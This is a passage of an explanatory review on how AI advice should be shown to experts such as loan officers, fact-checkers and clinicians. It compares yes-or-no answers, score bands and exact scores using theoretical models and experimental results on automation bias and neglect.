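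A yes-or-no answer replaces this boundary with just two cutoffs. Suppose the AI also gives scores of 10% and 40%, equally often, so that "below 50%" means 25% on average. Whatever the AI answers, the officer refuses the loan if her own estimate is below 25% and approves it if her estimate is above 75%. If her estimate is between 25% and 75%, she follows the AI's answer and makes the same decision as the Bayesian.

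The officer therefore stops making mistakes when she has only a moderate opinion about an applicant, but she ignores the AI completely when her opinion is strong. Whether her decisions improve overall depends on how many applicants of each kind she sees, which we can't determine from theory.

### One remedy for opposite biases

The lender could do better if it knew the officer's opinion of each applicant and could set the threshold for a yes-or-no answer accordingly. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a yes-or-no answer would then be the best possible display, and better than the exact score for any officer whose beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule.

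Suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 20% chance of repaying and again averages this with the AI's number. Suppose also that, among applicants she rates at 20%, every AI score from 0 to 100% is equally common. If she sees exact scores, she approves only applicants who score above 80%, although she should approve everyone above 50%. This is automation neglect. Telling her only that an applicant scores above 50% would not persuade her to approve. Telling her that the score is above 61% would, because scores in that range average 80.5%, which lifts her final estimate to just over 50%. She would then approve everyone above 61%, which corrects most of her errors but still leaves out applicants between 50% and 61%. If she had rated the applicants at 35%, "above 50%" would have been enough to persuade her and would have corrected all of her errors.

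Suppose a loan officer with automation bias has a sound private reason to doubt an applicant. If she weighed it correctly, she would approve him only with a score above 70%, but she trusts the AI too much and approves from 60%. If the AI tells her only whether the score is above 70%, she always makes the right decision. She approves when it is, since that is more than enough to persuade her. When it is below 70%, she has no reason to approve a loan that she would have refused without the AI.

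In both cases, the yes-or-no answer groups scores the officer handles badly with scores she handles well. A lender could therefore use the same method for staff who rely on the AI too much and staff who rely on it too little. In the Dreyfuss and Hoong model, a suitable threshold can fully correct automation bias, but it can fully correct automation neglect only if the neglect is mild.

*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives a general test of when categories can remove all the harm from biased reasoning. The categories must be "safe", meaning that the person makes the right decision in each one despite the bias, and "lossless", meaning that grouping the cases discards nothing a perfect reasoner would need. In the example, "above 50%" is lossless because approval is right at both 60% and 90%. It is safe if the officer's own estimate is 35%, but not if it is 20%. For a bank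 that should lend only above 80%, the same category would not be lossless, because it mixes applicants the bank wants with applicants it doesn't. Braghieri also proves that biased reasoning is hardest to correct with categories in the decisions where a perfect reasoner would benefit most from information.

### Where to put the threshold

A lender normally has to choose one threshold without knowing what the officer thinks of each applicant. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this threshold should be close to the score at which the AI would switch its decision if it were deciding alone. That score is 50% when both kinds of error are equally bad.

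Suppose every score is equally common and the lender raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. "Yes" now means an average score of 80% instead of 75%, and "no" means 30% instead of 25%. An officer who averages the AI's answer with her own estimate used to follow the AI when her estimate was between 25% and 75%. Now she follows it when her estimate is between 20% and 70%. But the AI also wrongly answers "no" for every applicant who scores between 50% and 60%. If few of the officer's estimates fall near the edges of her range, these wrong answers matter more than the change in when she follows the AI, and the lender should leave the threshold at 50%.

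The argument also assumes that the applicants on whom she follows the AI are fairly typical. If she followed it only on unusually risky ones, the best threshold for them could differ from the best threshold for all applicants. This problem disappears when the officer has no information that the AI lacks, because her opinion then doesn't help predict who will repay. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that in simulations with many different biases, the best threshold was usually at or near the AI's own switching point.

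When the expert has valuable private information, the best threshold for an AI's advice can be far from the one it should use when acting alone. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a case in which the person and the AI each know half of what determines the outcome. If approving a bad case is four times as bad as refusing a good one, an AI acting alone should refuse whenever the risk exceeds 20%. But its advice is most useful if it recommends refusal only above 50%, even if the person reasons perfectly, because splitting the cases evenly gives her more information to combine with her own. In this example, a small change in the threshold also has a large effect on who follows the advice, so the conditions for Dreyfuss and Hoong's result do not hold.

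### What the model assumes

Dreyfuss and Hoong assume little about how the officer reasons, except that her estimate never falls as the score rises. Double counting is consistent with this assumption. The radiologist in the earlier example saw a shadow and wrongly raised her estimate after a score of 30%, but a score of 60% would have raised it further.

The results for an officer whose opinion the lender knows also assume that she interprets a category sensibly. Her belief after seeing "above 50%" must be a weighted average of the beliefs she would have held at the exact scores it covers, but the weights can be wrong. Suppose she thinks an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying and takes "above 50%" to mean barely 51%. She will end up at 43% and refuse him, even if his score was 90% and she would have approved him had she seen it.

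Finally, the officer in the model gains nothing merely from agreeing with the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge that American mortgage lending is different, because a favourable answer from Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system makes a loan easier to sell. An officer may follow the answer for that reason rather than for the information it provides about the borrower.

### When the exact score is better

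Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that if the averaging officer's own estimate adds nothing, letting the AI decide would work better than showing her its output in any form. Lenders may still need a human to decide for legal reasons. In that case, a yes-or-no answer limits the damage from her estimate, but it doesn't combine her knowledge with the AI's.

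Agarwal and colleagues therefore study both which cases to automate and what to show people in the rest. Their method depends on one curve, V(x), which is the share of decisions that people get right when they see a calibrated score of x. If V is convex, people should see the exact score in every case they decide. For any two scores x and y, convexity means that

V((x + y) / 2) ≤ (V(x) + V(y)) / 2

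People are no more accurate at the midpoint between two scores than they are on average at the two scores themselves. Merging the scores into one category moves people to the midpoint, so it can't improve their accuracy.

The averaging officer's curve can have either shape, depending on how much her opinions vary:

| Her own estimate | Accuracy at 60% | Accuracy at 90% | Average with exact scores | Accuracy with "above 50%" |
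|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 35% | 40% | 90% | 65% | 75% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100%, equally often | 52% | 82% | 67% | 62.5% |

In the top row, her accuracy jumps as the score passes 65%, where she switches from refusing everyone to approving everyone. The jump makes the curve non-convex, and grouping the two scores moves applicants at 60% past the jump, so she approves them. In the bottom row, the jump comes at a different score for each opinion she might hold. Averaging over these opinions gives a smooth convex curve, and the exact score is better. A lender should therefore expect less from a yes-or-no answer if its officers' opinions vary widely for reasons unrelated to the score.

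The curve is always convex for a perfect reasoner whose information is independent of the AI's, but it may not be convex if the AI's advice affects how hard people work. If people stop looking carefully once the AI gives them useful information, it can be best to show the extreme scores and merge the middle ones into one category. If people under-react mainly to extreme scores, it can be best to merge the very low scores into one category and the very high scores into another, and show the rest exactly.

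V also shows which cases to automate. Someone who always follows a score of 90% will be right 90% of the time, so if people who see that score are right only 82% of the time, the AI should decide. Amin and colleagues reach a related conclusion about experts who double-count evidence. If such an expert already knows most of what the AI knows, it is never best for the AI to advise her. She should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

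The method of Agarwal and colleagues makes the strong assumption that people are equally accurate whether they see a category or its average. For example, they must be as accurate when they see "either 50% or 90%, equally likely" as when they see "70%". This fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the researchers' extreme example, the person has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI reports 50%, the evidence favors neither answer, and the person is right half the time. If it reports "either 0% or 100%, equally likely", which also averages 50%, the person already knows which of the two it is and is always right.

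Dreyfuss and Hoong raise this as an objection, because the AI in their lending experiment already had all the useful information the specialists had. In the fact-checking experiment that Agarwal and colleagues used, people's judgements overlapped much less with the AI's, and V was roughly convex. The two theories are compatible, because each covers situations the other leaves out.

They also agree more closely if the aim is to get people to follow the AI. Agarwal and colleagues find that a yes-or-no signal is best for this, even in their own setting. Following the AI is nearly the same aim as being accurate when the officer has no information that the AI lacks, but when she does, following it more often could lead to worse decisions.

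### When disagreeing is risky

Fear of blame can lead even an expert who understands a score perfectly to follow it too closely, like the doctor in the earlier example. McLaughlin and Spiess model this as an extra penalty for mistakes experts make when they go against the AI's advice. The penalty could be an audit, a lawsuit, or the greater regret people feel about a loss they could have avoided by following the advice.

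Let G be the profit lost by refusing a good borrower, L the loss from approving a bad one, and D the officer's extra penalty if she approves someone against the AI's advice and he defaults. She will override a recommendation to refuse only if she thinks that

chance of default ≤ G / (G + L + D)

Suppose the bank gains $1,000 (G) from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 (L) on a default. If the loan officer faces no penalty, she approves anyone whose risk of default is at most 20%, as the bank would want. If being blamed for a default feels as bad to her as losing another $5,000, she approves only up to 10%. She then refuses applicants between 10% and 20% whom she knows to be good prospects, and the bank loses the benefit of her private information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none.

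The designer can make the AI give the intimidating recommendation less often, which usually helps if the penalty is small. The designer can also add a "don't know" answer that carries no penalty. With that option, a well-designed system does at least as well as either the person or the AI alone.

The third remedy is for systems that show a risk score. A high score can act as an unspoken recommendation, so the designer hides scores in the middle of the range. Those scores are little help in judging which decision is right, so the officer loses little information and is free to use her own judgement. If she faced no penalty for going against a recommendation, hiding the scores would only make her decisions worse.

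Both theories favour showing less, but they recommend hiding different things. A yes-or-no answer hides the difference between 60% and 90% but draws a sharp line at the threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess would keep the differences among clear cases and remove the line. They also argue against adding a recommendation to a score that the expert can already see, because it adds no information and raises the penalty for disagreeing. A bank whose officers fear blame could therefore make their decisions worse by switching from scores to yes-or-no answers.

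A company that supplies an AI may also choose a coarse display for its own benefit rather than the expert's. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which the company shares the cost of errors with its user, who can pay to review a case more closely. The company does best by giving coarse advice that steers the user towards or away from a review, even if the user has no biases. This advice may group together cases from both sides of the threshold, and the resulting decisions can be less accurate than those of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Making the user bear more of the liability reduces the problem.

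### Why calibrated scores can still mislead

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, argues that exact scores can mislead an expert even when they are perfectly calibrated and she follows the sensible rule of trusting higher scores more.

Suppose the bank that should lend only above 80% has 200 applicants. To feel confident, the officer needs hard proof, such as a signed contract, when the AI's score is low, but only a tidy file when the score is higher.

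| | AI score 50% | AI score 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer confident | 20 applicants, of whom 18 repay (90%) | 60 applicants, of whom 45 repay (75%) |
| Officer doubtful | 80 applicants, of whom 32 repay (40%) | 40 applicants, of whom 25 repay (62.5%) |

The scores are calibrated, since 50 of the 100 applicants at 50% repay and 70 of the 100 at 70%. The bank should approve only the 20 applicants in the top left, which would earn it $10,000. But an officer who trusts higher scores more would never approve an applicant at 50% and refuse one at 70% if she felt equally confident about both. If she approves everyone she feels confident about, the bank loses $5,000, so the best she can do is refuse all the applicants. A yes-or-no answer would not help her either. It would be no for everyone, because both scores are below 80%, and the 80 applicants she feels confident about repay only 79% of the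 time, which is also too low.

The scores would be easier to use if they were aligned with the loan officer's confidence, meaning that repayment never became less likely as the AI's score and her confidence rose. In the table, the repayment rate falls from 90% to 75% as the score rises. The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the officer's confidence. She would record whether she felt confident, and the AI would then show her a repayment rate of 90%, 75%, 62.5% or 40%. The bank would need a record of her confidence from before she saw any advice, and enough past cases to estimate each rate.

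*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a card game. Three groups of players saw scores that were perfectly calibrated but aligned with the players' own confidence to different degrees. In the two groups with closer alignment, players who started with the worse guess were more likely to switch to the better one. Well-calibrated scores may also not be the best for teaching people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices improved more at judging their own certainty with an AI that understated its confidence than with a well-calibrated one.

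An expert could learn the table above from experience, but she would need many cases, because five levels of confidence and 100 possible scores make 500 combinations. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that perfect alignment makes this much easier, because the best policy is then a single cutoff on the AI's score for each level of confidence. She has only five numbers to learn, however finely the AI divides its scores. A yes-or-no answer would also simplify her task by reducing the 500 combinations to ten, but it would discard information that aligned scores keep.

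The proof assumes that the decision-maker finds out what happened in every case. A doctor who starts an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive will usually learn whether it was the right one. A loan officer doesn't find out whether the applicants she refuses would have repaid, so she cannot learn from the errors she makes because a score failed to persuade her.

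## What have experiments comparing yes-or-no advice, bands and scores found?

Loan specialists made more correct decisions when they saw only whether an applicant's AI score was above 50% than when they saw the score itself. In a larger experiment on fact-checking, people did equally well with exact scores and with three broad bands. In both experiments, people gave their own opinions too much weight, and letting the AI decide at least some cases alone worked better than any way of showing people its output.

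### A yes-or-no answer for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their theory in the autumn of 2024 on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, who had worked in lending for 12 years on average. Each specialist judged 10 practice applications without AI and then 50 more in five blocks of ten. The blocks came in random order, and each used a different display.

The applications came from real Home Credit customers but were cut down to the loan size, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in the current job. The AI had all of these facts. In most cases, the specialists estimated the chance of repayment before they saw any AI output, so the researchers could see how they combined their own estimates with it.

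The specialists had no AI in one block and saw its exact score in another. In the other three blocks, they saw a message that began with "Yes" if the score was above a threshold and "No" if it was below. They knew the threshold and how well the AI performed.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions | Difference from yes-or-no at 50%, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer at 50% | 73.8% | |
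| Exact score | 69.8% | −2.9 points |
| Yes-or-no answer at 30% | 68.8% | −4.0 points |
| No AI | 67.8% | −5.7 points |
| Yes-or-no answer at 70% | 66.6% | −5.8 points |

The adjustment in the last column allows for some blocks having easier applications than others.

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and the specialists' own judgement was less than two percentage points better. Seeing the exact score added another two points, which could be due to chance. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. The yes-or-no answer at 50% closed about a third of the gap between the specialists' accuracy with the exact score and the AI's accuracy alone.

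The benefit depended on the threshold. With a threshold of 70%, applicants who scored between 50% and 70% got a "No" although they were more likely than not to repay, and with a threshold of 30%, those who scored between 30% and 50% got a "Yes" although they were more likely to default. The specialists partly adjusted for this, approving more applicants after a "No" when the threshold was high than when it was low. They did not adjust enough, and a lender using either threshold would have done about as well by not showing them the AI's advice.

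### The good applicants they refused

The specialists' main mistake was relying too little on the AI. No applicant with an AI score of 33% or less repaid, yet the specialists approved 13% of them even when they saw the exact score. Without AI, they also turned down 26% of the people who would have repaid, compared with 23% when they saw the exact score and 17% when they saw a yes-or-no answer with a 50% cutoff. The yes-or-no answer reduced bad loans by less than it reduced these refusals. The specialists approved 41% of the people who would default when they saw the yes-or-no answer, compared with 44% when they saw the exact score.

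On average, the specialists followed the answer at 50% when their own estimate of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and went their own way otherwise. This is roughly what the theory predicts. Their accuracy shows the same pattern:

| Specialist's own estimate of repayment | No AI | Exact score | Yes-or-no at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 58.3% |
| 34–66% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 72.8% |
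| 67–100% | 75.9% | 77.9% | 82.8% |

No display helped with the applicants in the top row. The specialists thought these people would probably default, but more than 40% repaid.

The yes-or-no answer helped most when the AI's prediction was uncertain. For applicants with AI scores between 34% and 66%, specialists were right 66% of the time with the yes-or-no answer, 58% with the exact score and 61% with no AI. The yes-or-no answer seems to have made the AI's advice more persuasive by grouping these scores with clearer ones.

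### Who gained, and what they chose

Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the yes-or-no answer at 50%, about 3 seconds less than with the exact score.

Even so, when Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose a display for two final decisions, only 45 chose a yes-or-no answer, while 69 chose the exact score and 35 chose no AI. Half of the people who had done best with a yes-or-no answer chose the exact score. They may have misjudged what helped them, but each person had made only ten decisions with each display, so which one came out best was partly luck. Many of those who chose a yes-or-no answer set its threshold above 50%, where the experiment suggests it would help them less. Those who chose no AI were a few years older on average, and 40% of them had never used any AI.

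Compared with no AI, the yes-or-no answer at 50% appeared to help men much more than women, raising men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6 after adjustment for the applications they saw. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that both groups were equally accurate without AI, and so suggest that men gained more because they were more willing to use it. Before adjustment, however, women were right 69.7% of the time without AI and men 65.3%, and both reached about 75% with the yes-or-no answer, so men may have gained more partly because they were less accurate to begin with. When the yes-or-no answer is compared with the exact score instead, the difference between men's and women's gains could be due to chance.

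Specialists with fewer years in lending gained 7.2 points compared with no AI, and those with more years gained 3.7, but the sample was too small to establish that the gain depends on experience.

A separate test of automation neglect gave a clearer result. Specialists estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector labelled it defective, and again after an equally accurate AI did. The 113 people who gave the AI relatively less credit did 4.4 points better on loans with the yes-or-no answer than with the exact score, while the other 36 did 2.7 points worse. That loss could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups probably was not. This fits the idea that a yes-or-no answer mainly helps people who would otherwise give the AI too little weight. But the researchers compared ten pairs of groups, and some pairs will differ by chance.

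### How firm is the loan result?

After adjustment, the yes-or-no answer at 50% beat the exact score by 2.9 points, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to nearly 6 points. Among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, who made up about two-thirds of the sample, the adjusted gain was only 1.8 points and could be due to chance. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before an experiment, shows that the researchers cut the planned sample from 300 people to 150. But the yes-or-no answer beat the exact score whichever block it came in, which supports the result.

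The loans were also hypothetical, and the specialists were penalized equally for both kinds of error. A 70% threshold was unsuited to those equal penalties, so its poor result does not show that a high threshold would work badly for a bank that loses more on bad loans than it earns on good ones.

The most important limit is that the specialists knew nothing about the applicants that the AI did not, so any display that made them follow the AI more closely was bound to improve their decisions. An officer who has talked to the applicant may have good reasons to override the AI, and the same display could lead her to ignore those reasons. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information the AI cannot use, such as an interview.

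They also think lenders could do better by choosing a threshold for each specialist. They used each specialist's past decisions to simulate how that person would handle 1,000 new applications. The best threshold was 50% for 55% of the specialists, 70% for 30% of them and 30% for the rest. These individual thresholds raised predicted accuracy by 2.5 points over giving everyone the 50% answer.

Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment to test that prediction on 200 to 300 loan staff. Half would get a personal threshold, a quarter the 50% answer, and a quarter whichever display had done best on average in an earlier stage. The researchers added the last group in May 2025 and raised the target from 200 people, according to the change log in the AEA RCT Registry (2025). They planned to finish in June 2025, but in March 2026 the registry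 still listed it as ongoing, with no results.

### Scores and bands in fact-checking

Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory on Americans recruited online. The participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o (a leading model at the time), could not.

In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's exact score on the screen. Their accuracy followed a roughly convex curve, so the theory predicted that hiding detail would not help. In September, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. The table adds what the AI would have achieved alone:

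| Who decided, and what they saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the exact score | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three bands | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without a score otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with the exact score otherwise | 74.9% |

The bands covered scores below 40%, from 40% to 68%, and above 68%. Participants saw the average score in the band, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. Agarwal and colleagues compare the bands to a traffic light, but participants saw no colours or words such as "likely true". Losing the finer detail did not make them less accurate or save time, as they spent about 45 seconds on each statement with either display.

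Dividing the cases between people and the AI improved accuracy more than changing the display did. In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided alone when its score was below 33% or above 69%, because people who could see such a score were less accurate than the AI. People decided the rest. When the AI's score was 50%, no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. Showing them the score in these uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

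For the 227 radiologists, the effect of a similar division of cases was only calculated. Here the researchers worked out the division from the first group of people and then tested it on the second. They predicted 75.1% correct answers, and the division produced 74.9%. Their only clearly wrong prediction was for people without AI, who did about two points better than predicted. A likely reason is that the statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people.

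### Too sure of their own judgement

People who see an AI's score and still do worse than the AI may be giving too little weight to its evidence or too much to their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants' error was mostly giving their own evidence too much weight. Statements that participants said were certainly false were true 29% of the time, and those they said were certainly true were false 16% of the time.

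In the Grether model, where the correct weight for each source is 1, the fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. The radiologists' weights were 0.87 and 0.26. Both groups favoured their own evidence, the fact-checkers mainly because they overweighted it and the radiologists mainly because they underweighted the AI's.

The difference matters for training. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false. A participant's own evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which favours "false", and the AI's has a ratio of 3, which favours "true". If the two are independent, the odds that the statement is true are 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. A typical participant overweights her own evidence and underweights the AI's, treating the ratios as about 0.33 and 2.4. She therefore puts the probability at 44% and answers "false", although "true" is more likely. Training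 her to give the AI's evidence full weight would raise her odds only to 0.33 × 3 = 0.99, so she would still answer "false". Training her to weigh her own evidence correctly instead would raise them to 1/2 × 2.4 = 1.2, and she would answer "true".

In an analysis they did not preregister, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting overconfidence alone would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting neglect of the AI alone would have raised it by only 0.1. Perfect reasoning would have raised it by 2.2 points. They suggest that the fact-checkers may have differed from the radiologists because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

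The loan specialists were also professionals, but their results do not show which of the two errors they made. Either error would lead them to give their own estimates too much weight relative to the AI's score.

The AI's scores also affected how hard the fact-checkers worked. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score indicated it was certainly true than when the score indicated complete uncertainty. Their own evidence became only slightly less reliable, so hiding the exact score was not worthwhile.

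### Why did categories help in one experiment and not the other?

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the loan experiment compared exact scores with two categories and the fact-checking experiment compared them with three. Neither tested all three displays. With a middle band, people can also see when the AI is unsure, which they can't see from a yes-or-no answer. For their follow-up, Dreyfuss and Hoong have prepared instructions for a three-band display split at 50% and 70%.

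Chance could also account for much of the difference. The fact-checking experiment was large enough to rule out a big advantage for the bands, but not an advantage of about one point. The loan results are also consistent with a true advantage of one point for the yes-or-no answer.

If the difference is real, the best explanation is that the fact-checkers had information the AI lacked, because they could look things up, while the loan specialists did not. When the fact-checkers judged without the AI, their estimates correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Pushing them to defer to the AI would have made them discard some of what they had found.

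The experiments also worded their advice differently. Agarwal and colleagues showed every message as a percentage so that its phrasing would not influence people. The loan specialists saw "Yes" or "No", which sounds like an instruction even though it referred only to the score. The loan experiment can't separate the effect of that wording from the effect of hiding the number.

An older experiment suggests that such wording can matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Hammaad Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a deliberately biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the AI flagged a risk of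 violence instead of recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. A display that makes people follow an AI more readily therefore also makes them more likely to repeat its errors.

A simpler display might also lead people to check less. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants using an AI dashboard that summarised the data either heavily or lightly. Those with the heavy summary spent less time on the part of the dashboard that showed it. Across the experiment, people who checked more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants, so Kupfer and colleagues recommend summarising the data less. But a short summary takes less time to read, so spending less time on it does not prove that people were careless. The loan specialists were quicker and more accurate with the yes-or-no answer. They had little to gain from studying the application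 further, whereas someone choosing between job applicants may well find something the AI missed.

### Scores adjusted to the user's confidence

A designer can change a score to suit what the user already believes, instead of hiding part of it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in their card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They stated how confident they were, saw the AI's probability that the card was red, and could then change their guess.

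In the three groups with unadjusted scores, the researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards the players saw. Among players who first guessed the less common colour in the pile, closer alignment raised the share who switched to the more common one by at least 15 percentage points. A bank cannot copy this method because it does not control what its officers notice.

It could copy what the researchers did for a fourth group. They recalculated the AI's probabilities separately for four levels of player confidence, using games played by 302 other people.

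The recalculated scores raised the share of better guesses by about 2 percentage points. There was strong evidence that they less often misled players whose first guess was already the better one, but weak evidence that they helped players who started with the worse guess. The adjustment removed only part of the misalignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data or finer categories.

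The players were not experts, and none of them saw a yes-or-no answer, so the game does not show which approach is better. A yes-or-no answer is easier to introduce because it doesn't require recording each officer's confidence.

### What a better AI leaves for people to do

All of these experiments used AI systems weaker than those available in 2026. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their fact-checking results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran the model on 5,000 of the statements with web search, then used their accuracy curve to predict how people would respond to its scores.

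| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the exact score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI when confident, people with the exact score otherwise | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement raised accuracy by a little under one point with the older model but lowered it by more than three with the newer one. Under the best division of statements between people and the AI, people would still decide about one in seven. They would add almost nothing to accuracy, because most of those statements have scores at which people are barely more accurate than the AI.

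The estimate may even be too favorable to the people. When the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so the model is probably right more than 86% of the time. On the other hand, the model might have found the database online, but the researchers consider that unlikely because it still made so many errors.

The prediction also assumes that people react to a 90% score the same way whichever AI produces it. If they trusted a better model more, they would override its correct answers less often, and the loss from giving them the final say would shrink. They might also become less watchful and add less in the uncertain cases.

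Lending and triage could turn out differently, because people there may have information that even a better model lacks. A model with web search could access every source the fact-checkers had. But a better repayment model still can't account for an employer's plan to close the plant where an applicant works unless someone gives it that information.

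## Do explanations, confidence levels or a first independent judgement help experts spot AI errors?

Explanations mostly make people follow AI advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Asking people to decide before they see the advice does more to help them reject bad advice, though the clearest recent evidence comes from student teachers, not experienced professionals.

An increase in correct decisions doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at spotting an AI's errors. When the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy. If they start following its right and wrong advice more often by about the same amount, they are relying on it more without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

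### When an explanation exposes the flaw

An explanation describes what led to an AI's advice, such as the part of an X-ray that most affected its prediction. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a badly flawed model. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

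Some of the predictions came from biased models that relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted those signs. Jabbour and colleagues found that the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that the explanations did not prevent the harm. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points higher than without AI. For the explanations of biased predictions to help, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and then disregard the prediction.

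*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which explanations also added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

Some studies that report a benefit could not have detected over-reliance on wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI's advice was always correct, so anything that made people more willing to follow it would have counted as an improvement.

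### More agreement, but little more discernment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to both right and wrong advice. The 240 participants were lay people in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed every car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the verdict based on both, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the separate verdicts from photographs and specifications, a written explanation, or all of these.

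| What buyers saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Explanation as well | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Buyers in the last row followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often than those in the first row, and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. The AI was right 75% of the time, so accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4, or about 5 points. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by about a point. Even the best group would have been more accurate if it had accepted every verdict.

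Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. Buyers who could see that agreement followed 75% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.5% for buyers who could not. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Showing conflicting verdicts made no difference. Ignoring the conflict was reasonable in this experiment because it did not signal an error, so the result doesn't show what people would do if it did.

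### Explanations of loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested several ways of explaining a loan model's advice. The participants were 306 people recruited online, not loan officers. Each person judged ten applications alone and could change each decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

Most participants could also explore explanations, such as which facts mattered most to the prediction and what small change to the application would reverse it. One group used a dashboard, and two others used a scripted chat. For one of the chat groups, the script also addressed the reasons participants had given for their first decision. A fourth group could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 anything they liked.

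| Explanation | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

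People who saw any kind of explanation were much more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. The chatbot nearly tripled the time people took. The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. The percentages in the third column are imprecise because the AI was wrong on only three of each person's ten applications.

People who used the GPT-4 chatbot also had the poorest understanding of which facts drove the model's predictions. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who receive an explanation think they understand a system better than they do.

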